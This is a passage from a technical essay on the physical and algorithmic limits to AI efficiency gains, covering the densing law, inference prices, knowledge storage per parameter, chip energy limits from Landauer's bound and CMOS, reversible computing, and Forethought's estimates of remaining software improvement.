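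They did this for 29 open models and five tests of knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Llama-1, from February 2023, had a density below 0.1, while the best later models reached about 3. The highest density doubled every 95 days. According to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*, the version published in November 2025 covers 51 models up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, which is almost elevenfold growth a year.

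Part of this gain comes from using more compute in training. Llama-1 was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama-3 on 15 trillion, and Xiao and colleagues credit much of the rise in density to more and better data. A developer who trains a small model ten times as long saves compute on every answer but uses more in training. On a fixed stock of chips, the net gain is the compute saved on answers minus the extra compute used in training.

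The densing law also tracks the densest model at each date, whatever its score. Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing tests as models master them, but this can hide a floor, as it did in the simulated task.

Converting scores to sizes becomes unreliable near the top of a test. On an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100%, going from 90% to 95% takes almost four times as large a reduction in loss as going from 50% to 55%. A few points gained through luck or leaked questions can therefore look like a large gain in density.

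### Prices, with hardware and profit margins removed

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured cost in dollars, which includes the number of tokens a model needs. They took token prices from archived web pages dated April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the tokens each model used in Epoch AI's test runs. Then they fitted

log(price of the run) = β₀ + β₁ × (log-odds of the score) + β₂ × (time in years)

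Here β₂ gives the yearly change in price at a fixed score. The main estimates exclude any model that scored lower and cost more than an earlier one.

Prices can also fall because sellers accept lower margins or because chips get cheaper. To reduce the effect of margins, they repeated the fit with open-weight models only. Anyone can host these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. To remove the effect of chips, they divided the result by 1.43, assuming the same computing power costs 30% less each year.

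| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight, hardware removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 5.3× (2.4 to 11.5) | 4.6× (2.2 to 9.6) | 3.2× (1.5 to 6.8) |
| Mock AIME (competition mathematics) | 11.7× (5.3 to 25.9) | 4.7× (1.9 to 11.3) | 3.3× (1.4 to 7.9) |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 4.7× (0.7 to 32) | too few models | |

(The figures are yearly price reductions with 90% intervals.)

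So better software cuts the cost of a given score about threefold a year, or by half about every seven months. The hardware correction may be slightly too large. The title of the Epoch AI page that Gundlach and colleagues cite for it puts the improvement in performance per dollar at 30% a year, and dividing by 1.3 would give about 3.5×. The choice of models affects the result far more. When the researchers included every open-weight model, the yearly reduction on GPQA Diamond was only 1.2× before the hardware correction and 0.85× after it, which is no progress. They argue that many developers aim for speed or for other abilities, so those models are weak evidence of the lowest possible cost of this test.

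Threefold a year is much slower than the densing law's elevenfold. One reason may be that small recent models often write long chains of reasoning. A model with half the parameters that writes twice as many tokens has twice the density but uses no less compute.

Gundlach and colleagues also split the GPQA Diamond results by score. Prices fell 31× a year in the highest band of scores and 1.7× a year in the lowest. As on CIFAR-10, the lower scores may be closer to their floors. They suggest that distillation and mixture-of-experts designs may also have helped stronger models more. In their data, mixture-of-experts models do best at high scores, while ordinary models are still cheapest at low scores.

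Token prices alone are a worse guide because they don't hold the score fixed. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports a 600-fold fall from GPT-3 in 2020 to Gemini 2.0 Flash in early 2025. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) also starts with GPT-3 but ends with GPT-5.6 Luna in 2026, and reports only about a 60-fold fall. But it also finds that the cheapest class of models now matches the previous quarter's best on most tests of professional and agentic work, so the cost of a given score was probably still falling quickly in 2026.

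### How many bits a parameter holds

A model that has to answer factual questions without looking anything up must store the answers. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives the example of the year in which an institution was founded. If about 500 years are plausible, storing the right one takes log₂(500), or about 9 bits. Better reasoning can't reduce that, because nothing else the model knows implies the date. This gives a floor on size:

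least parameters = bits of facts needed / bits stored per parameter

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of knowledge a model can store per parameter. They trained models of many sizes on biographies of up to 20 million invented people, each with a name and a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. With 200 cities, 300 universities and so on, the details come to about 48 bits per person, and the name adds several more. From each model's accuracy, they calculated how many bits it must have stored. The result was about 2 bits per parameter across different sizes, shapes and architectures, provided each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training.

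Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used strings of random tokens, which contain no pattern to learn. The information in such a dataset is known exactly. Subtracting the bits that someone with the trained model would still need to reconstruct the dataset gives the amount the model has memorised:

bits memorised = bits in the dataset − bits still needed with the model

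They trained each model on larger and larger datasets until this number levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8.

The two numbers measure different things. Allen-Zhu and Li count facts that a model can use to answer questions, while Morris and colleagues count any information that helps reproduce the text. Other set-ups give lower values. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), small models that memorised random labels stored about 0.8 bits per parameter. Allen-Zhu and Li found 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared only 100 times in training, and 0.7 bits after they compressed the parameters to 4 bits each.

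Compressing the model's parameters to 8 bits each did no harm. Since an 8-bit parameter can't hold more than 8 bits, a model that already stores 2 bits of facts in each can improve at most fourfold, or two doublings. Most facts are further from the limit, because real training data repeat them less often and surround them with text of little value. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, capacity for facts seen 100 times fell 20-fold. Marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to twofold, so better training can still let a model store more facts.

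### Three years of halving

Suppose a model with 7 billion parameters reaches some score on a knowledge test today, and the size needed for that score keeps halving every 3.5 months. In three years, the size would halve 10.3 times, shrinking by a factor of about 1,250 to 5.6 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, a model that size could store 11 million bits, or 1.4 megabytes, which is enough for the facts about about 200,000 of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store only 2.5 megabytes.

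How much a knowledge test requires can only be estimated. Allen-Zhu and Li believe that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks, about 20 billion words, contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model could hold that much. The table shows when the trend would reach the floor if the test required only part of it:

| Share of that knowledge required | Storage | Least parameters at 2 bits each | Time until the trend gets there |
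|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 175 MB | 700 million | 12 months |
| 1% | 17.5 MB | 70 million | 23 months |
| 0.1% | 1.75 MB | 7 million | 35 months |

The smallest share, 0.1%, is about 20 million words, or 200 books of 100,000 words. A high score on a broad exam such as MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, plausibly requires knowing at least that much, since it is three or four books per subject. The shrunken model would fall slightly short even if it used every parameter for facts and none for understanding the questions. The smallest reference model behind the densing law had 5.2 million parameters, and models of that kind mostly guessed.

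This estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but that would move the date by only a year. Using 3.6 bits per parameter instead of 2 adds three months, and filling all 8 bits of every parameter adds seven months. Because the trend is so fast, even a very rough estimate of the floor is enough to show that the trend can't continue on a closed-book knowledge test for much more than three years.

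The floor applies to the model's total size, but a model doesn't have to use all its parameters for every token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested mixture-of-experts models that used only 8.8% of their parameters at a time, and ordinary models of the same total size stored only 1.3 times as many facts. A developer can cut the compute per token well below what the full size suggests, although the chips still need enough memory for the whole model.

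### Facts and reasoning since 2023

Li tested the densing law on factual knowledge alone. The test has 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, mostly about institutions, places and little-known computer scientists. Among open-weight models, ten times as many parameters add about 16 percentage points to the score. If facts followed the densing law, scores at a fixed model size should have risen by 1.3 points a month. Across 100 models released between September 2023 and June 2026, the gain was 0.13 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

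Li made the same comparison for four well-known tests, using scores that developers had published:

| Test | Models | Gain at fixed size, points per month |
|---|---|---|
| Li's obscure facts | 100 | 0.13 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 10 | 0.03 |
| MMLU | 30 | 0.58 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder, with more reasoning) | 25 | 0.82 |
| GPQA Diamond | 30 | 1.99 |

The more a test depends on reasoning, the faster models of a given size have improved on it. MMLU's place in this order is doubtful because many models already score too close to its maximum to gain much more.

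Li says the result falsifies the densing law for facts, which is fair for the specific rate the law states. The result is weaker evidence that storage hasn't improved at all. A gain of 0.13 points a month means that the number of parameters needed for a given score fell by a factor of 1.27 a year, with a 95% interval from a slight increase to a fall by a factor of 1.84. Li also chose questions partly by whether six reference models of increasing size got them right in the expected order, which favours questions that depend on size.

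Some evidence suggests, however, that better training can still help on tests of knowledge. On the test in *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026), a tenfold increase in size added 14.8 points for Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models but only 7.6 for the earlier Qwen3 models. The larger gain doesn't by itself mean that the newer models know more at every size, and differences in fine-tuning could also explain it.

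### Different rules, different floors

If a model can search a database, it doesn't have to store the facts in its parameters and needs only enough capacity to write a query and understand the results. The densing law's measurements and Li's both exclude such tools. Searching adds computation, because the model must read what it finds. A 7-billion-parameter model that processes 50 tokens uses about 7 × 10^11 operations. A model a hundred times smaller uses the same number if it must read 5,000 tokens of search results, although it needs much less memory.

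Reasoning may require very little stored knowledge. The rules of algebra are short, and a mathematics problem usually includes everything else needed to solve it. Nobody has shown how small a model can be and still apply such rules well. A smaller model may also need more steps, so the model that uses the least compute per answer could be much larger than the smallest one that works. Gundlach and colleagues associate about half of the progress in GPQA Diamond scores with higher spending per run. But extra thinking doesn't replace stored facts. In 30 comparisons by Li, it raised factual accuracy by an average of only 2.3 points and gave no benefit on the most obscure questions.

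Tuning a model to one test can make the floor seem far lower than it is. Learning 1,400 answers of 9 bits each takes 12,600 bits, or about 6,300 parameters, plus some way to recognise the questions. The model with 5.6 million parameters could store hundreds of times that much, so it could memorise the answers and know almost nothing else. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that some developers train on data resembling the tests and that this inflates density. If the model size needed for a given score on a published knowledge test keeps halving past any plausible floor, leaked questions are a more likely explanation than better storage.

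The floor therefore depends on whether the task supplies the facts or the model must store them. Progress should flatten first on closed-book recall of obscure facts, which by Li's measurements has hardly improved since 2023. Broad exams should follow, because they need both facts and skills. Suppose a 7-billion-parameter model uses 1 billion parameters for facts and 6 billion for skills. If the first number can't shrink and the second halves every 3.5 months, the model's size would fall 4.5-fold in the first year but only 1.5-fold in the second. The trend should last longest on tasks that supply the facts, such as mathematics problems or programming with the documentation at hand.

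## Energy per operation in computer chips

Better training methods and smaller models cut the number of operations an AI task needs, while chip designers cut the energy each operation takes. Designers usually measure their progress in operations per joule (a one-watt device uses one joule a second). Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy per operation for ordinary chips, and current AI chips use about three million times that minimum. But today's transistors will probably stop improving after roughly another 200-fold gain in operations per joule.

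### Landauer's bound

The physicist Rolf Landauer proposed the floor in 1961. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whatever its value was. Before the erasure the memory could be in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Its entropy, which measures how many states are possible, therefore falls by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy can't fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat. At temperature T this takes

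energy per erased bit ≥ kT ln 2

At room temperature, the Landauer bound on the energy needed to erase one bit is about 2.9 × 10^−21 joules, so one joule is enough for at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures. The bound doesn't depend on what the chip is made of. A colder chip has a lower bound, but even an ideal refrigerator would use all the energy the colder chip saved.

Ordinary chips erase information all the time. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, and otherwise 0. If the output is 0, the inputs could have been any of three combinations, and the gate keeps no record of which.

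### From erasures to operations

Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) converts the bound into FLOP per joule. An 8-bit operation takes in two 8-bit numbers and puts out one, so it loses about 8 bits. Forethought allows a little more for intermediate steps and rounds to ten erasures:

(3 × 10^20 erasures per joule) / (10 erasures per FLOP) = 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule

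It puts current chips at about 10^13 FLOP per joule, which leaves about 6.5 OOM of possible improvement.

The figure for current chips is about right for 2026. NVIDIA lists a peak of 17.5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second for its new Rubin chip and assumes 1,800 watts per chip in one configuration, which gives 9.7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. For a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of these chips, NVIDIA's figures give 7 × 10^12 FLOP per joule. Real programs reach only part of the peak speed, often less than half, but a two- or threefold correction is small compared with 6.5 OOM.

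The ten erasures are less certain, because a multiplier has many small gates, each of which can lose information. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) describes a 4-bit multiplier with 16 AND gates and 12 adders. If each gate and adder loses about one bit, a 4-bit operation takes roughly 30 erasures. The number of gates grows with the square of the number of bits, so an 8-bit operation would take 120 erasures and a 16-bit operation 480.

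| Precision | Rubin's peak, in FLOP per joule | Room left if erasures grow with the number of bits (5, 10, 20) | Room left if every gate loses a bit (30, 120, 480) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 1.9 × 10^13 | 6.5 OOM | 5.7 OOM |
| 8-bit | 9.7 × 10^12 | 6.5 OOM | 5.4 OOM |
| 16-bit | 2.2 × 10^12 | 6.8 OOM | 5.4 OOM |

The erasure assumption changes the estimated room for improvement by about one OOM. Precision matters much less, as long as the chip and the ceiling use the same precision. The H100, NVIDIA's leading chip of 2022, performs 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. Comparing that figure with Forethought's 8-bit ceiling would mix precisions and give 7.3 OOM of room.

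Comparing chips at different precisions also inflates measured progress. Efficiency rose 14-fold from the H100 at 16 bits to Rubin at 4 bits, but only 1.6-fold at equal precision. The remaining factor of almost nine comes from using shorter numbers. Designers can't keep shortening them for long, since 4 bits can be halved only twice before reaching a single bit.

### The limit of today's transistors

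Nearly all current processors use a technology called CMOS. Their circuits represent 0s and 1s by electric charge, and lose most of the stored energy as heat each time a transistor switches. Ho and colleagues estimate the least energy such a chip could use by adding the cost of switching transistors to the cost of charging the wires between them:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × wires × voltage²)

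Capacitance measures how much charge a wire takes up per volt. For each quantity, Ho and colleagues chose a range of values that the best possible chip might have:

| Quantity | Range | What stops it going lower |
|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch | 3 × 10^−20 to 10^−18 J | Random heat would flip the bit |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 to 3,000 | The multiplier's design and its control circuits |
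| Wire capacitance | 20 to 200 pF per metre | Insulating materials and the spacing of wires |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 to 190 nm | The size of transistors |
| Voltage | 0.1 to 0.6 V | On and off become hard to tell apart |

(They assume one wire per switch.)

If every quantity is set to the geometric midpoint of its range, switching and wires each use about 5 × 10^−17 joules. Ho and colleagues drew many random combinations from the ranges and got a geometric mean of 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. They divided by 16 to convert this to 16-bit operations, which gives 2.9 × 10^14 per joule, or 207 times the efficiency of the H100. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five either way, so anything from 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency would be unsurprising. The central estimate is 130 times Rubin's efficiency at 16 bits and 240 times at 4 bits.

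The energy needed to charge a chip's wires is proportional to the square of the voltage. Lowering the voltage from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut that energy 49-fold, but lowering it to 0.6 would cut it only 1.4-fold. In theory, transistors can work at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor that is on would pass at most about four times as much current as one that is off. Ho and colleagues expect the necessary error correction to cancel the savings.

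At 4 bits, this practical ceiling is more than 10,000 times lower than the ceiling from Landauer's bound. In the middle of the ranges, a reliable switch uses about 60 times as much energy as an erasure at the bound, because a bit stored with only the bound's energy would flip at random. The chip also makes 300 switches per operation, which is 60 times the five erasures in the first version of Forethought's count. Including the energy used by the wires accounts for the remaining factor of about four.

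The estimate is generous in one respect, because it covers only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. Fetching a single bit from main memory takes about 5 × 10^−12 joules today, more than 30 times as much as a 16-bit operation itself. Improvements to the processor also leave out much of a data centre's consumption. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, GPUs draw only about 40% of the power in AI data centres. If nothing else changed, even a GPU that used no energy would make the data centre only 1.7 times as efficient. (In practice cooler chips would save on cooling too.)

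In other respects the estimate is too strict to be more than a practical limit on computing, because it excludes analog and optical computing, chips that compute inside their memory, and circuits that recover the energy from each switch.

### Progress slowed far above Landauer's bound

For about half a century, the number of computations per joule doubled roughly every 1.5 years, a trend known as Koomey's law. After 2000 the doubling time lengthened to about 2.7 years, which reduced the gain per decade from about 100-fold to about 13-fold.

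A large part of the earlier progress came from Dennard scaling, which Robert Dennard and colleagues described in 1974. The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage. If engineers halve a transistor's length, width and thickness, its capacitance halves. If they also halve the voltage, each switch takes an eighth of the energy. Four times as many transistors fit on the same area and each can switch twice as fast, so the chip produces the same heat per square millimetre as before (1/8 × 4 × 2 = 1).

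Around 2005, engineers could no longer lower the voltage in proportion to transistor size, because transistors that switch at very low voltages leak too much current when off. With the voltage fixed, halving a transistor's size only halves the energy per switch. If the denser transistors also ran twice as fast, the heat per square millimetre would rise fourfold. Asterisk magazine noted in 2023 that clock speeds had been flat since 2004.

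Extending the 2.7-year doubling time back from the H100 puts 2005 chips about nine orders of magnitude above Landauer's bound. In the simulated task, a floor that far away would lower the returns to research by about one part in a billion, so the bound can't explain the slowdown. The slowdown happened because voltage, one of the factors in the energy formula, came close to its own limit while the other factors could still improve.

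Reductions in energy per switch had depended on shrinking capacitance and falling voltage together. When voltage stopped falling, progress continued at a slower rate, a different pattern from a logistic curve. A forecaster who knew only the distance to Landauer's bound would have wrongly expected the old rate to last for decades. It would also have been wrong to infer from the slowdown that chips were near their final limit.

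AI chips have improved somewhat faster than processors in general. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled every two years. Meta's MTIA was then the most efficient at 16 bits, at 2.1 × 10^12 operations per joule. Rubin's 2.2 × 10^12 is hardly better, but NVIDIA designed Rubin mainly for numbers shorter than 16 bits, and it is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

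Efficiency gains have halted even more clearly in supercomputers. TOP500's Green500 list ranks them by energy efficiency on a test with 64-bit numbers. The leader achieved 72.7 billion operations per joule in November 2024 (TOP500, 2024) and about 73 billion in June 2026 (TOP500, 2026). That is a gain of less than 1%, while growth of 40% a year would have produced a gain of 70%. The leading machines in both lists use the same NVIDIA chip, the GH200. Rubin's 64-bit circuits run at less than 1% of its 16-bit speed, so chips like it do little to raise this record. The plateau probably reflects what manufacturers chose to improve.

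### How long the room would last

A 200-fold gain is 7.6 doublings, and 6.5 OOM is 21.6. How many years that means depends on the pace:

| Efficiency doubles every | 200-fold gain takes | 6.5 OOM takes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 years (Koomey's law before 2000) | 11 years | 32 years |
| 2 years (AI chips) | 15 years | 43 years |
| 2.7 years (processors after 2000) | 21 years | 58 years |

At the rate AI chips are improving, today's technology would reach its limit around 2040. If the estimate of that limit is off by 0.7 orders of magnitude (about a factor of five), the date would shift by less than five years.

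These dates assume that efficiency keeps doubling at the same pace until it suddenly stops. If it instead followed the logistic curve of the simulated task, the gain would be 100-fold after 15 years and would take about 22 years to reach 180-fold. There would be very little warning, because a floor 200 times below today's energy per operation reduces the returns to research by only 0.5%.

Forethought rounds the possible improvement in chips to about 2 orders of magnitude with current technology and 6 if chips approach Landauer's bound. It counts operations per joule because multiplying them by the available power gives the total amount of computing. These limits matter for what Forethought calls an AI-technology explosion, in which AI systems improve both software and chip designs, but not for a software intelligence explosion in the strict sense, where the chips don't change. AI systems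 that improve chip designs could achieve the 7.6 doublings much faster than the table suggests, but they couldn't get many more from better designs of today's kind.

Energy is also still a small part of the cost of computing. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 in 2023 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000, so free electricity would make computing only 9% cheaper. If chips became very cheap, though, electricity would set a floor on the price. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar of electricity would buy about 10^22 16-bit operations at the estimated limit for CMOS, compared with 5 × 10^19 on the H100.

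### Reversible computing

Landauer's bound applies to erasure, so a computer that never erased anything could in principle go below it, just as radix sort avoids the minimum number of comparisons by not comparing. A Toffoli gate, for instance, can compute AND without erasing information. It has three inputs and three outputs, passes the first two bits through unchanged, and flips the third if both of them are 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two. Applying the gate again restores the starting bits, so no information is lost.

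A long calculation done this way piles up intermediate results. Erasing them would use energy, so the computer copies out the answer and then runs the calculation backwards until the intermediate results are gone. This un-computing takes extra steps, and storing the intermediate results takes extra memory.

The circuit also has to switch gently. An ordinary chip connects each wire or transistor abruptly to the full voltage V, which wastes ½CV² per charge however slowly the circuit runs (C is the capacitance). Adiabatic circuits raise the voltage gradually over a time T and then let the charge flow back into the power supply. If R is the resistance, the loss is about

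energy lost = (RC/T) × CV²

so taking twice as long halves the loss. With T at 20 times RC, the circuit loses a tenth of what an ordinary one would.

Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, points out that reversible logic is useful long before chips get near Landauer's bound of kT ln 2. When an adiabatic gate erases a bit, it can't return the charge and loses the full switching energy, which in today's chips is about a million times the bound. Avoiding erasure therefore saves energy on that scale.

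In practice slowing down helps only up to a point. Real circuits have a fixed loss in each cycle that doesn't depend on speed, and they leak current for as long as the cycle lasts:

total loss = (RC/T) × CV² + fixed loss + leakage power × T

Once an adiabatic chip loses more energy per operation to leakage than to switching, running it more slowly increases the total energy per operation. The chip therefore has a practical energy floor that can't be derived from Landauer's bound.

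Most adiabatic designs also carry every signal on two wires, which roughly doubles the number of devices. They charge every part of the circuit in every cycle, while in an ordinary chip only about 10% of the transistors typically switch. An adiabatic circuit would therefore have to recover about nine tenths of its energy to use as little as an ordinary chip. Adiabatic circuits compare better when they are busy all the time, and Thornton expects the technology to suit repetitive calculations, with conventional circuits handling control.

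AI can tolerate the loss of speed because its work is repetitive and many chips can share it. Hannah Earley, a founder of the British startup Vaire, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts energy use to a quarter. That figure applies to power, while the energy per operation falls by half. Twice as many chips can then do the same work with half the electricity. But at the H100's price, the buyer would spend another $30,000 on hardware to save $1,500 on electricity. The trade makes more sense if power is scarce, or if chips sell for close to what they cost to make.

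DeBenedictis (2026) reports in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* that about a dozen research programmes have made adiabatic test chips. Many worked as expected, but none reached the complexity of a commercial product. He mainly blames the inductors, the coils that store energy between cycles. A reversible chip draws about as much power as an ordinary one but returns most of it, so the coils have to store and release nearly all of it every cycle. If the supply lost a tenth of the energy each cycle, the chip could never save more than 90%, however good its logic.

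DeBenedictis proposes superconducting inductors, which hold more energy in the same area but have to be kept very cold. He calculates that one layer would be enough for a chip that controls a quantum computer, while a high-end AI chip such as NVIDIA's B200 would need hundreds.

Vaire puts ordinary inductive circuits on the chip. In May 2025, it said early tests showed it could halve the electricity needed for many computations. Nobody had independently verified this claim when Kahn (2025) reported it. That August, its test chip, Ice River, used about 30% less energy than a regular chip on the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

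Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that Ice River had an energy recovery factor of 1.77 for a set of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, a circuit that does arithmetic. If these factors compare energy use with and without recovery, the savings are 44% and 29%. The capacitor figure is close to the earlier claim, but the adder figure is the better guide to the savings in computing.

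Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had kept the logic on its first chip simple and unoptimised to concentrate on the power supply. Designers also lack good tools. Thornton found few programs that convert an ordinary circuit into an adiabatic one, and none that tried to minimise energy directly, so engineers still do most of this work by hand.

In proportional terms, the adder's factor of 1.41 equals one year of ordinary progress in AI chips. The result is a poor guide to how far reversible computing could go, because Vaire achieved it on a first chip with circuits far simpler than an AI processor's. A conventional AI chip would gain the same factor by using up about a fifteenth of the efficiency doublings CMOS has left.

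## Training an AI that can do AI research: how far software can still improve

In a software intelligence explosion, the chips stay fixed, so all the gains come from software. Nobody has proved the minimum compute needed to train an AI that can do AI research, or the maximum capability that a given amount of compute could produce, so forecasters work from a comparison with the human brain. In Forethought's August 2025 forecast, Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could still improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude after AI systems take over the research.

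### A human lifetime of learning

Forethought assumes that the brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second and that a person learns for 30 years, or about 10^9 seconds:

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP

For the AI, it assumes a training run of 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest lab could manage by the end of the decade. That is 10,000 times the compute of a human lifetime, so matching the brain's efficiency would be a gain of 4 orders of magnitude. Forethought widens this to a range of 2 to 6 orders of magnitude.

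The comparison assumes that a FLOP is equally useful for AI research whether an AI or a human expert's brain performs it. Forethought checks this against its definition of the AI, which replaces each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast. A lab that can train with 10^21 FLOP per second needs about four months to perform 10^28 FLOP. After training, it could use the same chips to run AI equivalent to a million brains. Replacing 1,000 researchers would take the equivalent of 900,000 brains, which is close to that million. But Forethought also chose the definition, so the check shows only that its assumptions are consistent with each other.

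The gap depends on how much compute it takes to train the first such AI. In March 2025, Forethought assumed a run of 10^29 FLOP, its guess for GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released. This made the gap 5 orders of magnitude and the total 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. The later range has a midpoint of 11 because Forethought assumed a more efficient starting point and the same limit. If researchers find much more efficient methods before AI takes over the research, less room for improvement will remain.

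### Beyond the brain

Forethought then lists seven reasons why a learning method could beat the brain, worth a further 4 to 10 OOM in total:

| Source of improvement | Possible gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| More data for the size of the network | 10 to 100,000× | Calculation from language models |
| Only data relevant to AI research | 3 to 10× | Rough count of hours |
| Better teaching material | 3 to 300× | Guess |
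| No biological constraints | 3 to 100× | Real constraints, guessed effect |
| Combining the best traits of different people | 3 to 10× | Rough calculation from IQ |
| A better learning algorithm | 3 to 30× | Guess |
| Better coordination between copies | 3 to 10× | Guess |

Multiplying the lower ends gives about 4 OOM, and multiplying the upper ends gives 14. The three gains supported by some calculation contribute 2 to 7 OOM, and the four guesses contribute another 2 to 7. Forethought considered 14 extremely high and suspected that it had counted some gains twice, so it cut the upper end to 10. It didn't change the lower end, although double counting would inflate that too.

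The seven gains are unlikely to all be at the bottom of their ranges, unless the same error makes all the guesses too high. If the gains were independent, and every value in each range were equally likely on a logarithmic scale, their total would average 8.9 OOM, with a 90% range of about 6.6 to 11.3. The midpoint of Forethought's range is 7 OOM, so its correction is fairly large.

More data could bring the biggest gain. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper found that a language model uses its training compute best with about 20 tokens of text per parameter. Forethought treats the brain's 10^14 synapses, the connections between its cells, as parameters and assumes that a person takes in one data point a second. A lifetime then supplies only one data point per 100,000 synapses. The Chinchilla results imply that a much smaller network trained on more data could match the brain's performance using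 far less compute. Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the study of progress in computer vision, calculated that this would reduce the compute needed by 4.5 OOM.

Taken literally, this is hard to believe, because it means that about 3 × 10^19 FLOP would be enough to match the brain. That is only four times the compute that Karpathy's version in the NanoGPT speedrun used to train a very small language model, and eight H100s could do it in a little over three hours. Forethought calls the extrapolation naive and says the brain may have a completely different balance between size and data.

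The result also depends heavily on what counts as a data point. A second of sight and hearing surely contains more than one token's worth of information. If each second counts as 100 data points and the brain's compute stays at 10^24 FLOP, the Chinchilla paper's formula gives a saving of about one order of magnitude, which is the bottom of Forethought's range.

An expert who studies for eight hours a day spends at most a third of their time on relevant learning, and probably much less, because some of that study goes to subjects such as poetry and history. For human variation, Forethought estimates that doubling the compute of a lifetime's learning is equivalent to a gain of about 30 IQ points. A gain of 100 points would then be equivalent to about ten times as much compute.

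Biological constraints make the brain less efficient, but no one knows by how much. Signals travel slowly through the brain, and each synapse adjusts only to its neighbours, while AI training can adjust a whole network at once. The brain also can't reuse the same connections in different places, as Transformers do. But chips are constrained too, especially by how fast they can fetch data from memory. Evolution also developed the brain's hardware and learning algorithm together, which AI researchers can't do if the chips stay fixed.

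Forethought gives one reason to be sceptical of the whole range, which is that the largest gain in training efficiency it found was 2 OOM in three years, for models at the level of GPT-2. Gains of 11 OOM do occur elsewhere in software. Algorithms for the maximum subarray problem became a trillion times more efficient on a list of a million numbers, but the starting method was very inefficient and the task needs almost no computation.

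### What the range means upwards and downwards

Forethought intends the 4 to 10 OOM beyond the brain as an upward limit, and expects much less room downwards. Its example of an impossible saving was training a human-level AI with the compute of one GPT-4 forward pass, and applying the full range downwards from 10^28 FLOP leads to exactly that:

| Gain | Training compute left | Time in which a brain does as much |
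|---|---|---|
| 6 OOM | 10^22 FLOP | 4 months |
| 11 OOM | 10^17 FLOP | 100 seconds |
| 16 OOM | 10^12 FLOP | a thousandth of a second |

OpenAI has not published GPT-4's size, but at two operations per parameter, a forward pass that uses 500 billion parameters takes 10^12 FLOP.

Even the middle row looks impossible with anything like current methods. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 10^17 FLOP is enough to train a 7-billion-parameter model on 2.4 million tokens, or about 18 books of 100,000 words. Training a model to do AI research with so little compute would require a method that extracts far more from each token, or one that doesn't update the whole model for every token.

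Measured upwards, a gain of 11 orders of magnitude means that 10^28 FLOP would produce an AI that the older methods could match only with 10^39 FLOP. Nobody could check this by running the older methods, because at 20 tokens per parameter the training run would need about 6 × 10^19 tokens, far more text than exists.

The upward measure can also break down if the older method stops improving at some level of capability, however much compute it uses. Any method that surpasses this level then counts as infinitely more efficient, even if it is only slightly better. The measure would overstate progress without limit in this case, whereas a proportional measure understates progress near a floor.

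Forethought illustrates the upward gain with an estimate from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He suggests that 6 OOM of effective compute might give 1,000 times as many copies of the AI, each thinking four times as fast and significantly more capable. But running that many copies at that speed on the same chips means cutting the compute per unit of thinking 4,000-fold, so this part of the gain is downward and has its own floor.

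### Whether fixed tasks can reveal an upward limit

The upward and downward limits are connected. Let F(q) be the least compute that can train an AI to capability q:

downward limit for capability q = F(q)

upward limit for compute C = the highest q for which F(q) ≤ C

Finding the upward limit at 10^28 FLOP therefore requires knowing F for capabilities that no AI has reached. Fixed tasks such as image classification and the NanoGPT speedrun provide information about F only at much lower capabilities, so even very precise measurements of them can't determine the limit that a forecast needs.

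A large saving in compute can also translate into only a few extra points of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, each additional percentage point required almost four times as much compute, so a method that reached 94% with a tenth of the compute would gain less than two points at the original compute. Whether that is a small or a large gain in capability depends on how much the extra accuracy matters, which the efficiency figure doesn't measure.

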